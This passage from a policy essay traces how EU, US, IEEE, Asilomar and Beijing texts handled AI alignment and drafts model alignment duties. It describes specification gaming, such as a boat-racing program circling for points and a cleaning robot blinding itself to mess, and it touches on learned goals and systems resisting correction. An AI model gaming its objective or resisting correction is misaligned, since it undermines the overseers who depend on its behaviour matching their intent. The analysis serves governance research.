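The Commission did not treat the resolution as discredited. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, recognised it as a crucial report on the legal questions around robotics, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The National Law Review reported that the Commission responded in May 2017 with plans on product liability, product safety, research funding, and certification and insurance for autonomous cars. In March 2018 the Commission invited applications for two expert groups, one on liability and one to write the ethics guidelines (European Commission, 2018). All of this came after the first headlines about electronic persons but before the open letter.

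The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the strategy that Nevejans had been worried about, followed in late April and did not propose electronic persons. The idea then lost its remaining support in official bodies. In June 2019 the expert group's second report urged policymakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. The liability experts reached a similar conclusion that November, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself accepted that such a status was unnecessary.

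| What the Parliament raised in 2017 | What followed at EU level |
|---|---|
| Ethics code for engineers and designers | Voluntary Ethics Guidelines of the expert group, 2019 |
| New liability rules | Product liability law of 2024 covers software; the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 |
| "Black box" recording | AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs |
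| Register of advanced robots | AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems |
| European agency for robotics and AI | No agency; an AI Office inside the Commission since 2024 |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | Not adopted for robots or AI in general |
| Electronic persons | Dropped |

The table shows that most of the practical ideas remained acceptable to EU lawmakers after the controversy. It does not prove that the resolution caused the measures in the right-hand column. Keeping logs is an obvious requirement for a machine that makes decisions, and the Commission might have thought of it anyway.

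### How far the case supports the credibility argument

A drafter may worry that one clause about the distant future would draw most of the attention to a document, and that opponents could then use it to portray the whole document as unserious. Lawmakers would become reluctant to rely on the document, and its usable duties would be lost. If this is right, even a well-founded warning may do more harm than good.

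There is strong evidence that the personhood clause drew most of the attention. In January 2017, just after the legal affairs committee approved the text, the Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’* began with the new legal status. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), an opinion piece written after the committee's vote, called it "a great shame" that most reports had led with personhood, since the code of ethics was more important. Academics took up the subject too, and Zevenbergen (2018) and his co-authors presented a conference paper on whether AI systems should be legal persons. In 2019, Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) still described personhood as the controversial subject of the report. The clause drew this attention even though it was the last of six options in one of 68 paragraphs and the Parliament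 had qualified it heavily.

Even a cautious footnote may do harm. The expert group put alignment in a footnote and called the section around it highly controversial, but this case suggests that journalists could have made a headline of it anyway.

The evidence that opponents used the clause to dismiss everything else is much weaker. The signatories began by affirming that EU rules for robotics and AI were relevant, ended by asking for a workable framework with safety at its centre, and attacked only one provision of the resolution, paragraph 59(f). Some press coverage was less careful. The first sentence of The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* applied the charge of superficial understanding to the whole resolution, whereas the signatories had made it against the argument for electronic persons. A reader of that article who had never seen the resolution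 could easily have concluded that the Parliament had written science fiction. The resolution's reputation was therefore harmed, but by how others retold the criticism.

The case gives little support to the idea that the useful duties were lost. Compulsory insurance and the compensation fund are the best candidates, because they appeared in the same paragraph as electronic persons and were not adopted. But the cost of insurance to companies is enough to explain some resistance, and the liability experts who rejected electronic persons in 2019 still considered compulsory insurance suitable for some risks, so they evidently could separate the two ideas.

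One case cannot show that speculation never does this kind of damage. The Parliament's resolution was hard to ignore because the Parliament is an elected body whose requests the Commission must answer. The expert group had no such power. Its guidelines were voluntary and depended on companies and governments wanting to use them, so ridicule might have harmed them more. The group also faced a risk that the Parliament did not. If the report about two of its members is right, a disputed passage could have led some members to withdraw before the guidelines were published.

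### Personhood and control are different subjects

The 2018 dispute was about who pays when a robot causes harm, and it hardly touched on whether a system pursues what people intend. But the Parliament had also written about control, and the history of that passage is more relevant to alignment than the history of electronic persons.

In its draft of May 2016, the committee warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, without preparation, this could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and perhaps even to ensure its survival. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file of changes members proposed that October, contains five amendments to this passage. Three liberal members, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted to keep only the claim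 that AI could surpass human capacity. The other three amendments softened the passage, including one from Delvaux that replaced "within the space of a few decades" with a long-term perspective.

The committee's final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), drops the words about control and survival and states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Two years later, the expert group similarly kept the names of the feared technologies but removed the reasons for fearing them. Both texts contain a claim that sounds like science fiction but no explanation of why it might matter, which is arguably the worst combination for their credibility.

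The members of the Parliament gave no reasons for their amendments, so fear of ridicule is only a possible motive. It is plausible for Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg, who also wanted to remove an opening reference to Frankenstein's monster. The open letter came more than a year later, so it cannot have influenced any of them.

Elsewhere in the resolution, the members called it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. This is a duty to achieve an outcome, and it is more ambitious than anything in the expert group's footnote on alignment. The signatories of the 2018 letter did not object to it.

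Nevejans had even supported the Parliament on this point. In her study for the committee, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she advised members to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction", and thought them wrong to mention robot consciousness. But she cited the warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015, and wrote that the draft's emphasis on keeping control of our own creations was "worth reiterating". She also advised dropping the term "smart robot", which she thought would frighten Europeans and hold back the industry. Nevejans, who led the campaign against electronic persons, therefore distinguished between two speculative passages in the same document and wanted to keep the one about control.

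Most objections to electronic persons do not apply to alignment. Legal personhood would move responsibility from the manufacturer to the machine, whereas a duty to check a system's goals would give the manufacturer more to do. That duty also does not require anyone to decide whether a robot resembles a company or a trust. The objection about overrating the technology applies to the expert group's footnote on self-improving AI, but not to the clinic's appointment software.

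The expert group had nevertheless placed alignment in section 5.5 of its draft, next to conscious machines with a possible claim to rights and machines that make their own moral judgements. The section could easily have looked like a revival of the idea of electronic persons to Chatila or anyone else who remembered the previous spring's row. This makes the members' wish to cut the section more understandable, but it was a reason to separate alignment from the other topics rather than leave it out.

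### Whether long-term risks distract from present harms

A related objection, separate from the risk of ridicule, is that time, money and political attention are limited, so whatever goes to distant dangers is not available for the people AI already harms. The researcher Kate Crawford argued in a 2016 newspaper article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that worry about an existential threat is a distraction from systems that may already be worsening inequality at work and in the courts. The journal Nature made the same argument in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, and added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate on regulation.

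In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied to the earlier form of the argument. They considered the division into two camps a mistake because the problems are connected. Research that makes today's systems more reliable and easier to understand may also help with more powerful ones, and the rules and institutions governments set up now will shape what they can do later. The drafters could have read this reply, since it appeared in January 2019 while the expert group's draft was open for comment, but it was only a two-page article in a new journal.

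Prunkl and Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) by questioning the labels. They found that people who use "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: whether a concern is about present or future capabilities, how soon its effects come, how certain it is, and how extreme it is. Alignment concerns differ on all four. The expert group's footnote described future capabilities with late, uncertain and extreme effects, while the clinic's problem involves present capabilities with immediate, fairly certain effects that are not extreme. Classifying alignment as a long-term concern therefore leaves out problems like the clinic's.

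In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Maas and Stix, who had coordinated the expert group, proposed a practical way for the camps to cooperate. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Someone worried about unfair benefit decisions and someone worried about superintelligence could both support a rule that developers must test whether a system does what it is meant to do. The call for regular assessments in the final Guidelines is a rough example. There was also some support across the camps. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about extreme risks, applauded the Commission's work on AI in its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020).

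These replies show that the two concerns are compatible, but not that people actually hold both. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, or about benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were in any case much more concerned about present harms than distant ones.

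This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extreme risk lowers public concern about other problems, at least after one brief exposure. It is less informative about legislators, journalists and funders, who have to choose what to work on. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Grunewald looked for such effects using evidence such as policy decisions, internet searches and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. He found little sign that present harms had lost attention or funding, although these trends have many causes and are not conclusive. The 2017 resolution is consistent with his finding. Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg tried to delete the passage on losing control, and also proposed a new one on discrimination, due process and transparency in machine learning. The final text contains both their addition and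 the claim that AI could surpass human capacity.

Distraction was a more concrete problem for the expert group than for the public. People can worry about two things at once, but the group had limited time, and the many hours it spent on general AI were not available for other topics. However, most of those hours went to arguing about whether general AI was realistic, and the members did not need to settle that question to ask designers whether a system's target serves its purpose.

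## What became of texts that did name alignment

Four texts from 2016 to 2019 named alignment or came close to it: a list of principles from a conference at Asilomar in California, a US government plan for AI research, draft guidance from the engineers' association IEEE, and a set of principles from Beijing that describes something close to alignment without using the word. These passages had very little effect, and the published reactions contain hardly any complaints that they were speculative. If naming alignment made an official text look unserious, we would expect more such complaints.

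### How the four texts put it

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together at Asilomar, where they agreed on the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Under Principle 10, "Value Alignment", people who design highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour "align with human values" for as long as they run.

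The Asilomar conference placed Principle 10, on value alignment, under "Ethics and Values" with safety, privacy and human control, and put superintelligence and self-improving AI in a separate group, "Longer-term Issues". The EU expert group later mentioned alignment only in its section on long-term concerns. Its members had the Asilomar list as a model for separating alignment from those concerns. Some of them knew the list well, because Floridi and his co-authors had used it as a source for the five principles in the group's draft.

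The US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* was published in October 2016 by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. The plan addresses alignment in two places. First, it lists "goal misspecification" among four ordinary safety problems: people find it hard to translate their goals into computer instructions, so a programmer may give a system goals that differ from the intended ones. This is what went wrong with the clinic's appointment software, and the plan describes it without mentioning superintelligence. Second, besides verification against a written specification, the plan calls for better methods of validation, which establishes that a system meets its user's operational needs, a check the clinic's software would have failed.

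The other passage, headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", concerns systems that might one day rewrite their own software. It calls for research on systems that check their own behaviour against the designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, methods for inferring what users value, and values that provably survive self-modification. The EU expert group raised the same worry in footnote 20 of its draft but did not list these research topics. The American authors called for this research even though they wrote elsewhere in the plan that most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades away.

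The longest treatment of alignment is in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public comment with a seven-page chapter on general AI and superintelligence. IEEE has more than 400,000 members, and over a hundred experts worked on the draft. The chapter warns that when a system's objective is specified incorrectly or imprecisely, the resulting behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. It also says that safety would be difficult to add late, and compares the problem to the programming language C, whose designers saved memory by storing text in a way that left a weakness attackers were still exploiting decades later.

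The chapter gave fairly practical advice. Research teams should build secure testing environments, make a system's reasoning understandable to its operators, and ensure they can shut it down or modify it without resistance, a property called corrigibility. Organisations should also set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events call for a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations or resisting correction. The EU group later called for "regular assessments" but specified no such triggers.

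The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose drafting was led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say that research and development should "conform to human values" and call for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. A clause on long-term planning encourages research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence. Of the four texts, this is the weakest on alignment. The words about human values apply to what researchers do, as in the OECD text, and controllability means that people can steer or stop a system, whatever goal it is pursuing. The principles came out on 25 May 2019, too late for the drafters in Brussels or at the OECD to use.

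### Whether readers dismissed them as speculative

The Asilomar list is the best test because it was widely read and looked furthest into the future. The organisers surveyed the participants and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported, according to the Future of Life Institute. The list now has 5,720 signatures. The early signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning; and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook (Future of Life Institute, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018).

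In its resolution ACR 215, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature expressed support for the principles "as guiding values" for AI development and public policy. It reproduced all 23, including those on superintelligence and self-improving AI. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* lists 73 sponsors, and nobody in either chamber voted against the resolution. The vote came four months after the open letter against electronic personhood in Europe.

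The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had nothing to gain by opposing a statement that required no spending and bound nobody. When the Assembly considered a nearly identical resolution five years later, no organisation registered support or opposition. The vote shows that the subject did not embarrass lawmakers, but they may also have paid it little attention.

Researchers did criticise Principle 10, but for other reasons. In interviews published by the Future of Life Institute, one doubted that anyone could align a system perfectly and would have preferred wording like "we'll do our best". The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to the word "highly" because he thought even systems with little autonomy should be aligned with human values. He added that people needed to worry about enforcing the principle today. Read strictly, Principle 10 exempts the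 clinic's software, because nobody would call an appointment book highly autonomous. Walsh's change would have included it. The interviewees were sympathetic to the project, so we cannot infer from their comments what a hostile reader would have said. Still, the first researcher objected to promising a result, and Walsh's objection was nearly the opposite of calling the principle speculative.

President Obama discussed general AI in an interview around the time the US research plan came out. According to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by MIRI, a research institute that works on alignment, he considered it "a reasonably long way away" and had told his security team to worry more about nearer threats, but he still saw a case for precaution. The Trump administration's 2019 update to the plan kept the passages on misspecified goals and value alignment word for word,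 and added that designing value alignment into systems "remains an open research area". GCRI (2022), an institute that studies global catastrophic risks, agreed with that sentence in comments to the White House science office. It also mentioned that some media websites' recommendation algorithms already increase engagement by promoting extremist content.

Officials from rival parties kept the passage, so evidently neither side found it embarrassing. They may have kept it out of inertia, though, since the 2019 update left most of the older text unchanged and put new material in separate boxes.

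The few Chinese reactions do not suggest ridicule either. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) presented the Beijing Principles mainly as an appeal for countries to work together. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) described them as bland and unsurprising on the surface, but credited them with moving the global discussion forward. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation*, placed the Asilomar list in a tradition that began with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942. Asimov's laws come from a short story, and the European signatories of 2018 had complained about a link to science fiction, but the think tank mentioned the laws as an early sign of a lasting and serious concern.

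### The chapter missing from IEEE's 2019 edition

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is the only one of these texts that lost its material on general AI. The drafts of 2016 and December 2017 had a chapter on the subject, but none of the 2019 edition's eleven chapters is about general AI or superintelligence. The editors explained in the acknowledgements that "for timing reasons" they had been unable to include the work of three committees, which covered general AI, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). They described the work as ongoing and wrote that IEEE might publish the chapters once they had passed review.

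This explanation is plausible. Extended reality is neither speculative nor especially controversial, so its absence suggests an ordinary delay. But its committee was added late, while the chapters on general AI and autonomous weapons had been in the draft since 2016. Two of the original eight subjects, probably the most disputed, therefore failed to get through review in more than two years. A disagreement that nobody wants to announce can slow a review, though there is no direct evidence of one here. We can say only that IEEE did not give being speculative as a reason for leaving the chapters out.

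Some people belonged to both the IEEE initiative and the EU expert group. Chatila, a member of the expert group, chaired the initiative, and Dignum, who reportedly threatened to leave the expert group over its long-term passage, sat on the initiative's executive committee. Richard Mallah, who led the committee on general AI with Malo Bourgon, also sat on the executive committee. It is unknown whether any of them argued about the chapter, but Chatila, at least, almost certainly knew that specialists had already turned worries about misaligned AI into recommendations for laboratories.

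IEEE kept alignment in its 2019 text after dropping the chapter on superintelligence. The editors wrote in the introduction that the full benefit of these technologies depends on their being aligned with society's values and ethical principles, and they kept a long chapter on how to build a community's norms into a system. One of the eight general principles also requires those who create and operate a system to provide evidence of its "effectiveness and fitness for purpose". A clinic following that principle would have had to ask whether its average waiting time was a good measure of how soon patients see a doctor. IEEE could drop superintelligence and keep the everyday problem of alignment because it had covered them in separate chapters.

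### What the clauses led to

The only instruction in California's 2018 resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles is for the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the member who proposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) recommended a new resolution repeating that support and noted that the principles are not legally binding. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0, and it then went to a Senate committee, the last step listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96*. The Assembly committee also summarised other AI bills from that year, which proposed an inventory of high-risk decision systems, a state office for AI, a working group, and rules for automated decision tools. None of the summaries addresses whether a system pursues what people intend, although in 2018 the legislature had supported the principle that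 it should.

The US plan was more likely to have practical effects, since it was meant to guide spending. The government had put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI research in 2015, according to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*. But the plan is a general framework for investment and imposes no duty on anyone who builds or sells AI. It lists value alignment as one of several safety topics that need funding, but doesn't reserve a sum for it.

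The 2019 update lists programmes that agencies had started since 2016 under the strategy on safety and security. The research agencies of the intelligence services and the Defense Department had three new ones, all to protect AI systems from attack. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had committed itself in general terms to leadership in military ethics and AI safety. No programme on the list was about misspecified goals or value alignment. The list is only a selection, and agencies may have funded such work through ordinary grants. Even so, defence against attacks appeared under the same strategy in 2016 and had produced programmes with names and managers within three years, possibly because the agencies already had people working on attacks and a clear idea of what would count as success.

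When the first draft appeared, IEEE had three standards projects under way, on ethical concerns in system design, transparency and data privacy. None of them is about general AI, but the system design project comes close to everyday alignment. IEEE published the result in 2021 as a voluntary standard, which has designers collect the values of the people a system will affect and turn them into requirements. The standard prescribes a process, and an outsider can check whether a company has followed it. It belongs to the initiative's work on design methods and shows no sign of drawing on the chapter on superintelligence.

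China is the only case where similar clauses soon appeared in national policy. On 17 June 2019, three weeks after the Beijing Principles, a government expert committee issued eight principles. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* classes them as aspirational. They include steadily improving controllability and continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced AI. These clauses closely resemble Beijing's, but three weeks is a short time for one text to influence another, and both groups may have drawn on ideas already in circulation. Either way, the clauses appeared only in voluntary principles and did not become a test or an obligation.

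| Text | Passage on alignment | Reception | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values | 5,720 signatures; critics wanted a weaker promise or a wider scope | Symbolic support from California |
| US research plans, 2016 and 2019 | Misspecified goals and value alignment as research topics | Kept by the next administration | No alignment programme among those listed in 2019 |
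| IEEE drafts, 2016 and 2017 | Chapter on general AI, with testing and review boards | Left out of the 2019 edition "for timing reasons" | No known standard from the chapter |
| Beijing Principles, 2019 | Research to conform to human values; controllability; research on general AI | "Bland", but a step forward | Similar clauses in national principles |

These results are meagre, but properties that every framework included have not done much better at the technical level. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) analysed 436 AI ethics charters and studied how Europe is turning such principles into standards. She found that even fairness is difficult to translate into technical requirements. Standards bodies avoid hard choices and write general texts that largely repeat the charters. The lack of a technical standard for alignment is therefore not good evidence that it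 was too vague to include.

Gornet also writes that the expert group's work notably influenced the AI Act, so the group's seven requirements had a route into binding law, whereas the Asilomar Principles and the IEEE drafts had no comparable sponsor. A clause on alignment might therefore have had more effect in the Guidelines than in any of these four texts.

### How much the comparison can bear

Four cases are very few, and they are less independent than they appear. The Future of Life Institute organised the Asilomar conference. Mallah, who co-chaired IEEE's committee on general AI, worked for the same institute, and Bourgon worked for MIRI. The US plan quoted an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and cited papers by alignment researchers. Three of the four texts thus partly reflect one small research community's success in getting its concern written down. Committees whose members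 had to be persuaded first, as in Brussels, might have had a different experience.

Low stakes may also explain the mild reception. The dispute over electronic persons was about who pays for harm, whereas nobody stood to lose money or rights through Principle 10 or a paragraph on research funding. The EU Guidelines were voluntary too, but the Commission was considering legislation and companies were watching, so more people would have had a reason to attack an alignment requirement there. Contempt is also hard to find in the record, because officials who think a document is silly usually stop reading it rather than publish a rebuttal.

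With these reservations, the comparison is evidence against the fear that the word "alignment" alone would have made the Guidelines look ridiculous. By the time the expert group finished in April 2019, the Asilomar list, the 2016 US plan and both IEEE drafts had been public for more than a year, and none had provoked a reaction like the one to the clause on electronic persons. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the group's internal problem, which was that it needed the agreement of members with opposed interests. Participants at Asilomar had chosen to attend a conference on beneficial AI, and the organisers could publish a principle that a tenth of the participants did not support.

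## What an alignment duty could have required in 2019

In both the draft and the final Guidelines, the expert group begins its passage on long-term concerns with the premise that engineers "precisely specify" the targets of all current AI. If that is true, a machine's goals can go wrong only when future machines start setting their own.

The premise is true in one sense, because a learning system trains by raising or lowering a number that engineers have to define exactly. The clinic's target was precise, but a precise target can still differ from what the people who set it want. By April 2019 researchers had published a good deal about that difference.

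### Evidence that precise targets can miss their purpose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its vision or cover the dirt with something it can't see through. If another robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, and its designers cannot list every object it should leave alone. Sometimes the designers know what they want, but checking it often is impractical. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a lost phone, but nobody wants it to ask about every item.

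"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers five problems, and the first three concern the objective. The other two are dangerous experiments during learning and conditions that differ from those in training, the last of which is close to what the expert group called robustness. The paper assumes that a designer may have only an informal idea of the task and may write down the wrong formula for it. It also holds that such accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. A member of the expert group who disliked talk of general AI could have taken the whole problem of wrong objectives from this paper without bringing in general AI.

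Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program that researchers had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players without having to finish the course. The program had not malfunctioned, because the points for targets had changed the best strategy from racing to circling, as DeepMind (2020) later explained.

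*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected more cases from researchers who breed programs by scoring many candidates, keeping the best and varying them again. In one large group of anecdotes, the score the researchers had chosen differed from what they thought they were asking for, and a loophole was often simpler to find than a real solution. In April 2018 an AI researcher also put a master list of specification gaming cases online, with 30 entries at first. It is harder to believe that careful wording is enough after reading thirty cases than after reading one, which tends to look like a loophole the designers should have closed.

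A sceptical drafter could still have discounted much of this. Nearly all the cases came from video games, simulations and small experiments, and a collection of anecdotes doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Nobody had published a figure for commercial products. Amodei and colleagues themselves thought that systems which only make recommendations to people had relatively limited potential for harm, and worried more about systems that directly control something like an industrial process. The evidence showed that engineers can't be relied on to specify the right target, but it didn't show how much damage wrong targets were doing.

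### What researchers could already do about it

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried to train programs without a written target. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to give behaviour a score, and the first program trains to raise that score. The person meanwhile keeps comparing new clips. The predictor turns its scores for two clips, A and B, into the chance that a person will prefer A:

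P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people choose A, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. The predictor adjusts its scores when people's choices differ from its predictions.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the programs learned most of them to some degree. On Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were too short to judge. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody could easily have written a formula. People judged fewer than 1% of the program's actions. The researchers estimated that about five hours of comparisons would cost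 $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

The experiment also included a check that a rule-maker could have borrowed. The researchers knew the true score for each game and robotics task, but hid it from the program and used it only to see whether the program behaved as they wanted. A measure that the system never trains on can show when it is meeting its training target without doing what its designers intended.

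Another result shows why one check is not enough. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so the same rally went on forever. They concluded that feedback has to continue as the program learns.

These methods could reduce or expose a gap between a system's target and its purpose, but they couldn't certify that the system had the right goal. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its own suggestions for the boat race, which included learning from human players and from many similar games. A program that learned from ordinary racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences might wrongly assume the same in a setting where the consequences are serious.

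The expert group was well placed to hear about this work. One of its 52 members, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded CSER, the Cambridge existential risk centre whose researchers had replied to the draft. Another, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The expert group was meeting on 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model based on the transformer. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the web, but it could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent. It did not fit the group's description of current AI, because it was not confined to one domain and nobody would want to use it for its precisely specified target, predicting the next word. But its results on the other tasks were mostly poor, and the group had less than five weeks until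 its last meeting, so it would be harsh to blame the members for not rewriting a contested paragraph in response.

Another idea came too late for the frameworks. In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can give a system a goal its programmers never wrote down. They imagined a program rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. If all the doors in training are red, it may learn to head for doors or for anything red, and its score will be the same either way. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. They called matching the written objective to people's intentions outer alignment, and matching the learned goal to the written objective inner alignment. They also thought the conditions under which a system develops a goal of its own were very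 poorly understood.

The drafters can't be faulted for not having read Hubinger and colleagues' paper, which came out in June 2019. However, part of its idea came from a November 2018 paper by Leike and others, which described a gap between the reward a system trains on and the behaviour that results. A well-read drafter could therefore have known the outer problem well by April 2019 and had some warning of the inner one.

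### Three model clauses and an invented example

This knowledge could support some duties much better than others. The clauses below are invented examples. They use "should" because the Guidelines were voluntary.

| Type | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome duty | The goals of an AI system should match the intentions of the people who design and use it. |
| Process duty | Before release and after every major change, the provider should record the result it intends and the objective the system optimises, test whether the system can do better on the objective while doing worse on the intended result, and keep the means to correct or withdraw the system. |
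| Review duty | The provider should repeat the assessment every year, and whenever the system gets a new objective, a new group of users or a new kind of task. |

A hypothetical video service trains its recommender to increase the time people spend watching. In a trial, a new version raises watch time from 50 to 56 minutes a day but lowers the share of users who call their time on the service well spent from 75% to 69%. The company has to decide whether to release the new version.

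Under the outcome duty, the company would have to show that the recommender's goal matches people's intentions, so it would first have to decide whose intentions count. The new version serves the managers well if they want more viewing, but it serves users worse than the old one if they want videos they are glad to have watched. In its draft, the expert group had sided with users by naming recommender systems among the tools that should serve a user's own idea of well-being. Siding with users still leaves open how large a gap is acceptable. No recommender pleases everyone, so on a strict reading every such service would be in breach.

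An auditor could confirm both figures but would have no rule for deciding from them whether the company had met the duty. The company could then comply on paper by declaring that it had always intended to increase watch time. Such a duty rewards providers for having low ambitions or not disclosing higher ones.

Outcome duties can work. EU law had long required consumer products to be safe without listing every way to make them so, and courts and standards bodies worked out the details. They could do so because an unsafe toaster causes burns that an investigator can examine. In 2019 there was no accepted test for whether a learning system had the right goal, and nobody could identify a neural network's goal by examining its inner workings. An outcome duty on alignment would have stated a worthy aim and left others to define it.

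The process duty is less demanding and more effective. Before the trial, the company would write down that it wants people to find videos they are glad to have watched, and that the recommender optimises minutes watched. Anyone who compares the two can see that the recommender might increase minutes watched without helping people find such videos. The company would then need a measure that the recommender doesn't train on, such as the satisfaction survey, and a way to go back to the old version.

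An auditor could check several things here without any theory of machine goals:

- whether the company wrote the record before it saw the results
- whether the survey answers played any part in training
- how many people answered, and who they were
- whether the person who approved the release had seen both figures
- whether engineers can actually restore the old version, which the auditor can ask them to demonstrate

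The number of answers is easy to overlook, but a company can avoid finding a significant difference by running a small survey. If 1,000 people rate each version, a fall from 75% to 69% is about three times the standard error, the usual measure of how far such a difference varies by chance. If only 100 people rate each version, the same fall is smaller than one standard error, and the company can truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

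The company could also comply only on paper in other ways. It could record its purpose as "an engaging experience", which minutes watched will always appear to serve. For its second measure, it could choose the number of videos started, which tends to rise with watch time. It could also survey only regular users, leaving out those who gave up on the service, just as the clinic never counted the patients who stopped calling. Having an outside adviser choose the second measure would prevent some of this. If the company later trains the recommender on survey answers as well, the survey is no longer an independent check, and someone has to find a new one.

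Even after an honest assessment, the company could record the 8% fall, decide that the extra viewing is worth it, and go ahead with the release. One can see this as the clause's main weakness or as the reason a committee could have agreed to it. The clause would still help, because the managers could no longer say they didn't know about the fall, and a board member, a regulator or a court could ask why they proceeded.

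The clause works best when the provider has a definite purpose for the system, and OpenAI had none for GPT-2. It could have recorded the objective, predicting the next word, but had no single intended result to compare it with. A company that built GPT-2 into a product for summarising letters could have made the comparison, since it could check the summaries against the letters. The clause would therefore have reached general-purpose models only through products built on them. It would also have been weaker against learned goals of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, because a test that uses only red doors will never show what a system does with blue ones. A careful tester would include situations unlike those in training, but could not include all of them.

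The review duty covers changes after release. The new recommender may attract few complaints in its first month. Over the following year, video makers may learn which clips it promotes and make more of them, or children may start using a service that the company had tested on adults. The yearly check would catch the first change, and the second would trigger an extra check because it involves a new group of users. The Pong result was early evidence that an initial check can miss what a system learns later.

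An auditor could easily verify compliance with the review duty because it produces dated documents, but the company could fake it just as easily by copying last year's assessment and changing the date. If the company updates the recommender a little every week, each update may also be too small to count as a new objective, even though together they amount to one. The clause could prevent this by requiring the company to compare the current recommender with the version it last assessed in full.

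These requirements would be excessive for some systems. The expert group noted in its draft that a system recommending songs raises less sensitive questions than one recommending medical treatment, and a spam filter has little need for an annual report on its purpose. But larger services could meet the requirements with modest effort. A service with enough users to run a trial can survey 2,000 of them, and the clinic could have looked through its phone log in an afternoon.

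### What the assessment list already asked

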